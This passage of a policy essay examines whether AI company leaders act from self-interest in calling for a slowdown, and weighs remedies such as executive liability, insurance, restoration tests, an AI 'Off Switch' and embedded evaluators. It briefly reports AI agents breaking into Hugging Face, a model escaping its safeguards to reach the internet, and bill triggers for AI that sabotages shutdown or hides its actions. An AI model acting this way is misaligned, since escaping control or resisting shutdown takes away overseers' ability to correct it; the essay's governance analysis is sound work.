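The executive's reason is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic had kept its commitments while they were only a small burden. In May 2025, for instance, it activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, a burden it considers reasonable. It gave up the promise that could have made it fall behind in the race. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen them again.

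The arithmetic leaves out the benefit that rivals may copy one company's restraint, which can cut the risk by more than that company's own share. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and those companies usually then took more interest in the practice. But the policies that rivals copied in 2023 required little of them at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that stays in front to set a good example also speeds up its rivals.

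### The call for everyone to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says two things changed his mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

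His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. Barnett's critic had guessed that AI leaders would want the same amount of time.

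Rivals agreed within hours. Altman wrote that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called it the "right path forward" and linked it to his own July proposal for a body that would test new models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Musk qualified his support, adding that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they developed (Outlook India). He also had a commercial reason to be friendly, because Anthropic was a large customer for his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

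Before the essay appeared, OpenAI had recently consulted lawmakers on whether a coordinated pause would break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, according to a Wired report cited in Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, including a government power to temporarily halt the development of dangerous models.

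By Barnett's own test, at least two leading companies want everyone to go slower than they are willing to go alone. He could reply that they had changed their minds about the risk. Amodei says that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so Barnett may have described the companies correctly in 2025. But new evidence about the risk can't explain why a company that now wants to slow down asks for its rivals to be made to slow down too, and the critic's account of the race explains this much better.

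### How Washington and Beijing responded

President Trump refused the next day. He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would then overtake the United States. Some officials were more receptive. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, called Amodei's steps "pretty sensible" and a possible model for the private sector, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*.

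China objected to the essay for a different reason. Amodei had asked the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to deny it the most advanced chips, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)). China's objection is understandable, since the proposed slowdown would preserve an American lead.

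The calls still had a small effect. They helped produce the White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, argues that binding rules became more likely after Democrats won the midterm elections by a wide margin. Public pressure may therefore produce the binding rules that the executives' appeal to the president did not.

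### What the companies did without an agreement

OpenAI slowed down the most, but mainly after things had gone wrong. In September it paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also began writing an explicit argument, before any large reinforcement learning run, that the training would be safe. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

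Anthropic's restraint came later and is better evidence of foresight. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no security incident prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if safety work fell short. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

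The waiting period shows unusually clearly how acting alone differs from acting together. Anthropic committed itself to 14 days, but Amodei asked Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every developer. He evidently thinks the longer wait is worthwhile, and that its drawbacks for Anthropic are acceptable if rivals must wait too.

The six-week delay to pretraining is also small beside the problem Amodei describes, since he had hoped for an extra year or two. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it won't, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Amodei defends the delay on the grounds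 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of anyone's lead.

Investors didn't seem to punish Anthropic for the delay, though executives often give that risk as a reason not to slow down. Its shares rose 15.9%, or $14.57 each, on the day of the announcement, which made each founder's stake worth about $3.5 billion more. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, since the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters had just reported that Anthropic was about to announce something important about encryption. Perhaps slowing a little loses developers less than 5 units, in which case they could bear more of it than they have tried.

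### Did the leaders act from self-interest?

A company that would lose by slowing down alone can gain from a law that slows everybody, so it can sincerely ask for one out of self-interest. The AI leaders who called for regulation asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. President Trump thought their calls were too strange to be sincere. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them, and called the whole thing "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

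A law can also slow some companies more than others. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the proposal looked like regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is real but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." The proposals would require rivals to do what Anthropic already does, and Karpf expects the company to revise them whenever they hinder it.

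Altman did delay OpenAI's listing. He told Fortune that the company would not go public before 2027, and that doing so in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the safety concerns. But the month before, OpenAI's finance chief had told employees that a listing could come as early as 2027 if business kept improving, so Altman may have given up only a date that OpenAI was already unlikely to meet.

Sacks offered another selfish motive when he told the executives that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, developers acted on a loss they foresaw, and premise 3 is too strong as a general claim about them. But to win a lawsuit, somebody must prove damage and trace it to a product. A company might owe billions if its model helped wreck a power grid, but it would owe nothing if its model gave ministers such good advice that they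 stopped thinking for themselves.

Fear of lawsuits doesn't fit Amodei especially well, either. In a passage from his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that obeying AI regulations should not protect companies from liability. Warnings can also add to a company's legal trouble, so an executive who cared only about lawsuits might do better to keep quiet about the danger. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November and quoted the companies' own leaders on how dangerous AI is, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*.

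Companies also need to keep their staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei's first essay came out four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". An executive who saw good researchers leaving would have a selfish reason to promise more caution, even if he expected no catastrophe.

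Conscience is a simpler explanation for at least some of this. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considers Amodei mostly honest and points out that he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape any. Amodei also has strong personal reasons to want AI quickly. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei has survived cancer. If conscience moved him to slow down anyway, that would not affect premise 3, which concerns only self-interest.

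### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that drew a much harsher conclusion from the same facts: "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). It accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people eventually signed, including Nobel laureates and some who want AI to advance faster.

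The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the signatories, accused Anthropic's leaders of boasting to investors about the same process they warned the public about. The company's share documents support his accusation. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that they describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, possibly giving Anthropic a competitive advantage. In September, Amodei had given that process as his first reason to slow down.

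This is the behaviour described in Barnett's test, where a company asks for a brake on everyone while pressing ahead itself. Some of it may be hypocrisy, but a company would behave in much the same way if it sincerely wanted a joint slowdown and believed that falling behind would only hand the lead to somebody worse. It is easier to tell the two apart by looking at how a company treats actual legislation. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, though Anthropic counts the resulting laws among the successes of its policy. If the allegation is true, it is stronger evidence of hypocrisy than the racing is, because a state law is one of the few things that could have slowed Anthropic's rivals as well.

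The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a worldwide halt to superintelligence, warns against relying on AI executives at all. Its essay *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* says that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. Even if they did not, another company would carry on. Replacement is less certain at Anthropic, whose founders hold most of the shareholder votes. OpenAI's pause in September showed that a chief executive can slow a company without losing his job, but pausing for a few weeks is much less drastic than shutting the company down.

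### Which dangers do they foresee?

The dangers that moved Amodei were close and dramatic. He expected that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. A loss of 100 units in one year is worth 95 today, so slowing down alone is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that loss by just over 5 percentage points. For a loss of influence 50 years away, the same company would need a cut of 57 percentage points. A founder could therefore act on the first danger and ignore the second without being inconsistent.

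He also needed an event to convince him. He writes that OpenAI's incident was easy to dismiss because nobody got hurt, but that every company should act as if it had happened to them. His foresight was partly a matter of taking another company's small accident seriously. That was prudent, but gradual disempowerment may involve few such accidents. If a bank lets AI choose its investments and makes more money than ever, that won't frighten other banks.

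In September, Altman named two ways AI could go very wrong: people could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could gain too much power. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying the second could be "extremely dystopian". But his self-interest gives him a reason to prevent the second only if he expects someone else to gain that power.

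Altman and Brockman came closest of these leaders to addressing gradual disempowerment when they proposed, on 30 November, limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. They thereby acknowledged that obedient AI, and not only rogue agents, could leave people powerless, which is evidence that developers can foresee the problem. But a limit on the most capable systems would not stop much weaker ones from replacing the workers in a hammer factory or the assessors at an insurer.

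A slowdown prompted by sudden dangers could still give people more time to deal with slow ones, and Amodei counts time for public debate among its benefits. In Musk's version, companies would keep developing AI but withhold it. Society would come to rely on AI more slowly, while the companies gained systems that nobody else could use. That might postpone everyone's disempowerment but make it easier for a few people to seize power.

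In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the pace of new models. None would limit how many decisions a bank or ministry may hand to a model that works as intended. Such a limit would directly reduce Anthropic's sales, whereas a shared pause in training would leave its customers paying for the models they already use.

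## Making costs arrive earlier or keeping control recoverable for longer

Lawmakers could make it more likely that developers suffer from gradual disempowerment while it can still be reversed. They could make developers pay sooner for other people's loss of influence, or they could keep that loss reversible for longer.

The two changes work best together. In the invented society that needs three years to take back control, developers who wait until they have lost half their influence act too late, even if they lose it at the same time as everyone else. If recovery took one year and developers responded to a 25% loss, they could lose influence two years later than everyone else and still act in time.

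A third approach relies less on developers' self-interest and gives outsiders the access and the measurements they need to step in.

| Remedy | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Executive liability | Legislators and courts | Executives may become too cautious about useful products |
| Deferred pay | Company boards, or regulators who can overrule them | Some talented people will work elsewhere |
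| Compulsory insurance | Legislators and insurers | Premiums, which small developers may be unable to afford |
| Minimum human participation | Legislators and the institutions that use AI | Slower and sometimes worse decisions |
| Unaided practice and restoration tests | The institutions that use AI, and their regulators | Staff time and disrupted services |
| Capacity to halt AI development | Governments, above all those of the United States and China | Intrusive monitoring, and a powerful tool that someone could abuse |
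| Embedded evaluators | Developers, or governments that compel them | Salaries, and the risk that trade secrets leak |

### Holding executives personally liable

If executives are personally liable, a court can fine or imprison them as well as punishing the company. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times argues that owners, managers and officials should face civil and criminal penalties for damage that AI causes.

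Like lawsuits against companies, this would work best after a dramatic failure such as a wrecked power grid. Gradual disempowerment may leave no single act to prosecute and no identifiable victim. Suppose 4,000 employers in a region each hand a few more decisions to AI every year, until residents have little say in how anything is run. Every contract is legal, and no single sale makes a noticeable difference. A resident who sued would have to pick a defendant and prove what the region would have been like without that company.

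Even an obvious disaster can be hard to prosecute. Since 2016 it has been a crime in Britain for a senior manager to recklessly take a decision that causes a bank to fail. A prosecutor has to identify the decision and show that the manager knew the risk and that the decision caused the failure. If a society drifted into dependence on AI, there may be no such decision.

Lawmakers could instead punish executives for breaking a duty, whether or not anyone can trace the harm. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and a wilfully false certificate can lead to 20 years in prison. The head of an AI company might similarly have to certify how well its largest customers could work without its models. Those customers could still become dependent on the models, but the executive could not later claim ignorance.

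Companies often pay their executives' legal costs or insure them against lawsuits, so a law meant to penalize a chief executive might cost only her company or its insurer money. The law would have to restrict these protections to have much effect on her.

The White House has mostly relied on existing law. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its AI task force, pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws in an October interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks this is far from enough. In NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he argues that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm to Americans. Florida's suit against Altman will test how much existing law covers.

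### What the bank failures of 2008 suggest about deferred pay

A company can also hold back part of an executive's pay for years and cancel it if things go wrong, or take back money it has already paid. The 2008 financial crisis is a useful test of whether this would make executives more careful.

The top five executives at both Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost a great deal when their investment banks failed, but still came out well ahead. *The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, calculates that between 2000 and 2008 they received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman from cash bonuses and share sales. That was considerably more than their shares had been worth at the start of the period. The finding contradicts a common assumption that the banks' leaders had been ruined too, which had led many people to conclude that pay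 could not have encouraged the risks.

The Bear Stearns total averages $280 million across the five positions, about what each Anthropic founder received from selling shares in November. That sale was only about 1% of each founder's wealth, so a collapse would cost them a far larger share of it. But they could all live in luxury on what they have already taken out.

Deferred pay would have left the bankers with more to lose, but it is less clear that it would have made their banks safer. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, 2011) found that banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders before the crisis did no better during it, and some evidence suggests they did worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis, and they lost enormous sums.

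The two studies are compatible. An executive who sells $200 million of shares in good years and then watches another $500 million vanish has lost a fortune and is still rich. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result is the more troubling for deferred pay, though, because it suggests that the chief executives did not see the crisis coming. Holding back a founder's money gives her a reason to avoid a danger she recognises, but it can't make her recognise one. A large stake can also encourage risk, since shareholders keep the profits if a gamble succeeds and can lose no more than their investment if it fails. (This was one crisis, and a comparison between banks can't fully separate the effect of pay from other differences between them.)

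Deferral would also have to last much longer for gradual disempowerment. After the financial crisis, British regulators gave banks seven years to reclaim a senior manager's bonus, or ten if an investigation was under way. Under that rule, a bonus paid to a founder in 2027 could not be reclaimed after 2037, even if nobody noticed until 2045 that people had lost control. Holding back pay for 20 years might cover the delay, but few people would accept it. Most of a founder's wealth is also in shares, so a useful rule would have to restrict share sales too.

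### Why insurance suits boilers better than lost influence

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. An insurer would charge at least $100 million a year to cover it. If better safeguards halved the chance, the premium could fall by $50 million, so the developer would have a reason to adopt them this year.

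Insurers also have a reason to inspect what they cover. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It grew into the TÜV, a system of independent inspection that now covers cars and medical devices.

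But the loss of human influence is harder to identify than a boiler explosion, and an insurer can't set a premium for it without knowing what would count as a claim, how much to pay and whom to pay. Money would also be a poor remedy for people who no longer had any power over how the economy worked. Insurance could make developers more careful about agents that escape, but it would probably do little about obedient AI. The controls that Mascellino describes in the White House accord of September 2026 include neither insurance nor deferred pay.

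### Keeping people able to decide and able to do the work

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They would base each minimum on what makes a decision in that area legitimate and what would let people reverse it.

The exact number of human and AI votes on a committee matters. If three people and two AI systems decide by majority vote, one person who always votes with the AI systems is enough to give them control. If a committee has four people and one AI system, the other three people still have a majority when one person always votes with the AI. The people also need the right to make their own proposals.

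A law can more easily require four people to take part in a decision than make them think about it. Officials who have 90 seconds for each case will approve nearly everything, yet the institution will still appear to be under human control. A minimum would therefore need to cover officials' time and competence as well as their number.

Competence requires practice without AI, which can take a lot of time. The defence official could do in 20 minutes on Claude what took him four hours at work. If he had to do a tenth of such tasks without AI, the average task would take 42 minutes. If he had to do a fifth without AI, the average would be 64 minutes, and in the simulation in *The enrichment paradox*, that proportion of unaided work still did not prevent most of the skill loss. A company that required this practice when its competitors did not would be at a severe disadvantage, so a regulator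 would have to require it of them too.

Keeping a small group in practice is much cheaper. The US Navy had stopped teaching most of its officers to navigate by the stars, but brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because it feared attacks on satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it, helped the Navy design its course. A country might likewise pay a few hospitals and tax offices to keep working without AI, so that others could learn from them later.

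Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they have kept the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A ministry could, for example, test whether it can send out at least 60% of its payments on time during two weeks without AI. If it failed, it would know where to train people.

Managers could easily make such a test too gentle. They might announce it months ahead, bring back retired staff for a fortnight, or let the ministry rely on banks that were still using AI. An unannounced test that covered a ministry, its bank and its software supplier together would be more informative but more disruptive. Officials would have to use simulations to test services where a mistake could kill someone.

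In late 2026 these ideas remained mostly recommendations. The main federal AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, concentrates on the companies that train the most capable models. Businesses that only use other companies' AI would have the lightest duties, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That focus suits the danger of a model helping someone build a weapon, but it puts little pressure on businesses that are handing their decisions over to AI.

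### Building the means to halt AI before anyone needs them

People who might one day want to stop AI development could start the halt later if they prepared for it in advance. Suppose it takes four years to write the laws, train the inspectors and learn to monitor the necessary computer chips, and one year to carry out the halt. A government that had already prepared would need one year instead of five.

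*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with extinction, calls this preparation an "Off Switch". It consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI on demand. The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about whether to halt AI could still agree that it should be possible. But the paper acknowledges that an Off Switch would be difficult to build and would delay some of AI's benefits. A government that could switch off everyone else's AI would also have a great deal of power, and the paper rates the remaining risk of a harmful lock-in as medium. It rates the risks of lost control, misuse and war as low.

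More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for something similar in July 2026, and Amodei signed their letter. They said that tools for slowing automated AI research did not yet exist and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The letter is one of the better examples of developers acting before they had suffered a serious loss, but what it proposed would require little sacrifice from them unless someone used the tools.

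The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the same month, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their own models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Most of the triggers listed in Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* concern disobedient AI, such as a system that sabotages its own shutdown, hides what it is doing or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that killed 10 people or did $100 million of damage would also count. None of these triggers would apply to a model that followed every instruction while a ministry lost the ability to govern.

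The bill could also require developers to move the affected services to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. That would keep hospitals open, but if the backup is also an AI, people would be no closer to running the hospitals themselves. The plan should also include restoration tests, because a halt requires trained people who can take over.

Fines under the bill could reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). OpenAI takes in that much in less than five hours. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes the bill, told Reason that companies might do only what the government required instead of competing on safety. He also doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough in a real emergency. Speed would matter less in a slow process, where officials would have months to act, but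 they would need a trigger that a slow process could set off.

No American law could halt AI in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause for this reason, saying in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the US and China, with checks that don't require either country to trust the other. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave today's safe applications available. Such an agreement could stop better AI from making more people dependent, but it wouldn't help those who already depend on existing AI. In late 2026, neither government was close to accepting it.

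### Giving outsiders a desk

Outsiders can raise an alarm before developers feel a loss, if they can see what is going on. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the AI evaluator METR office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can publicly object if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much.

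In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report, finding that part of it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Evaluators who work inside Anthropic could also watch how the company makes decisions. They might notice before the managers do that the managers have stopped rejecting Claude's proposals.

Anthropic's terms were not always this generous. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with. Because companies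 grant access voluntarily, they can offer the next evaluator worse terms.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report relayed in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

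Financial ties also threaten evaluators' independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though it wants pooled or government money to replace this eventually. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers called for evaluators that have no other significant business with AI developers. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard because it also helps its clients adopt Claude. It earns money when businesses hand work to AI, which makes it poorly suited to warn them that they have handed over too much.

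Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron as a warning, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and overlooked signs of fraud. METR avoids this particular conflict by taking no money from AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But Sacks and other critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

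Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it says the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for an agency that can give orders, while METR can only publish. Even officials with more authority than METR can fail. Staff from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York monitored Lehman on site from March 2008, and it went bankrupt that September.

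The White House has started to set dates for outside review. The six companies that signed its accord agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promises remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The administration's task force should also report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, based on the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

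The FRONTIER Act would require outside review. It would license competing verification organisations, hold them to one public standard and let the government revoke the licences of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. That change would be essential for addressing gradual disempowerment, which may never look imminent.

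In September the bill's Republican sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach the House floor in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, and suggests that states may act faster than Congress. For three years, the combined package would override state laws on how companies build AI, so it could also remove some of the protection that states provide.

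### Limits that don't wait for anyone to feel alarmed

Even a well-informed evaluator may not know when to insist on a halt, so governments could decide in advance what measurement should trigger a limit. International bank rules adopted after 2008 work this way. A bank whose capital falls below a set level has to restrict dividends and discretionary bonuses, even if nobody has proved that a particular loan was reckless or identified a victim.

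A similar rule for AI could tie developers' wealth to whether other people can still manage without their models. Suppose regulators run restoration tests at the 100 largest institutions that use a developer's models. If at least 60 pass, the developer's founders may each sell up to $1 billion of shares that year. If only 50 pass, they may sell half as much, and if fewer than 40 pass, they may sell none. A founder would then feel a cost from gradual disempowerment while she was still in charge and recovery was still possible, even if her company's profits were rising.

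The founder doesn't control how many people a hospital trains, and might think it unfair to suffer for the hospital's choices. But she could offer cheaper contracts to customers who keep their staff in practice, or design products that require people to do some of the work. She could also lobby for easier tests, so neither she nor her customers should design them. She may also already have enough money not to care.

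Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, partly because it couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had reached a dangerous level. It is much easier to check whether a ministry sent out 60% of its payments on time. Governments could begin these checks in their own offices in 2027, probably without a new law, while many of the staff still remember how they did the work before AI.
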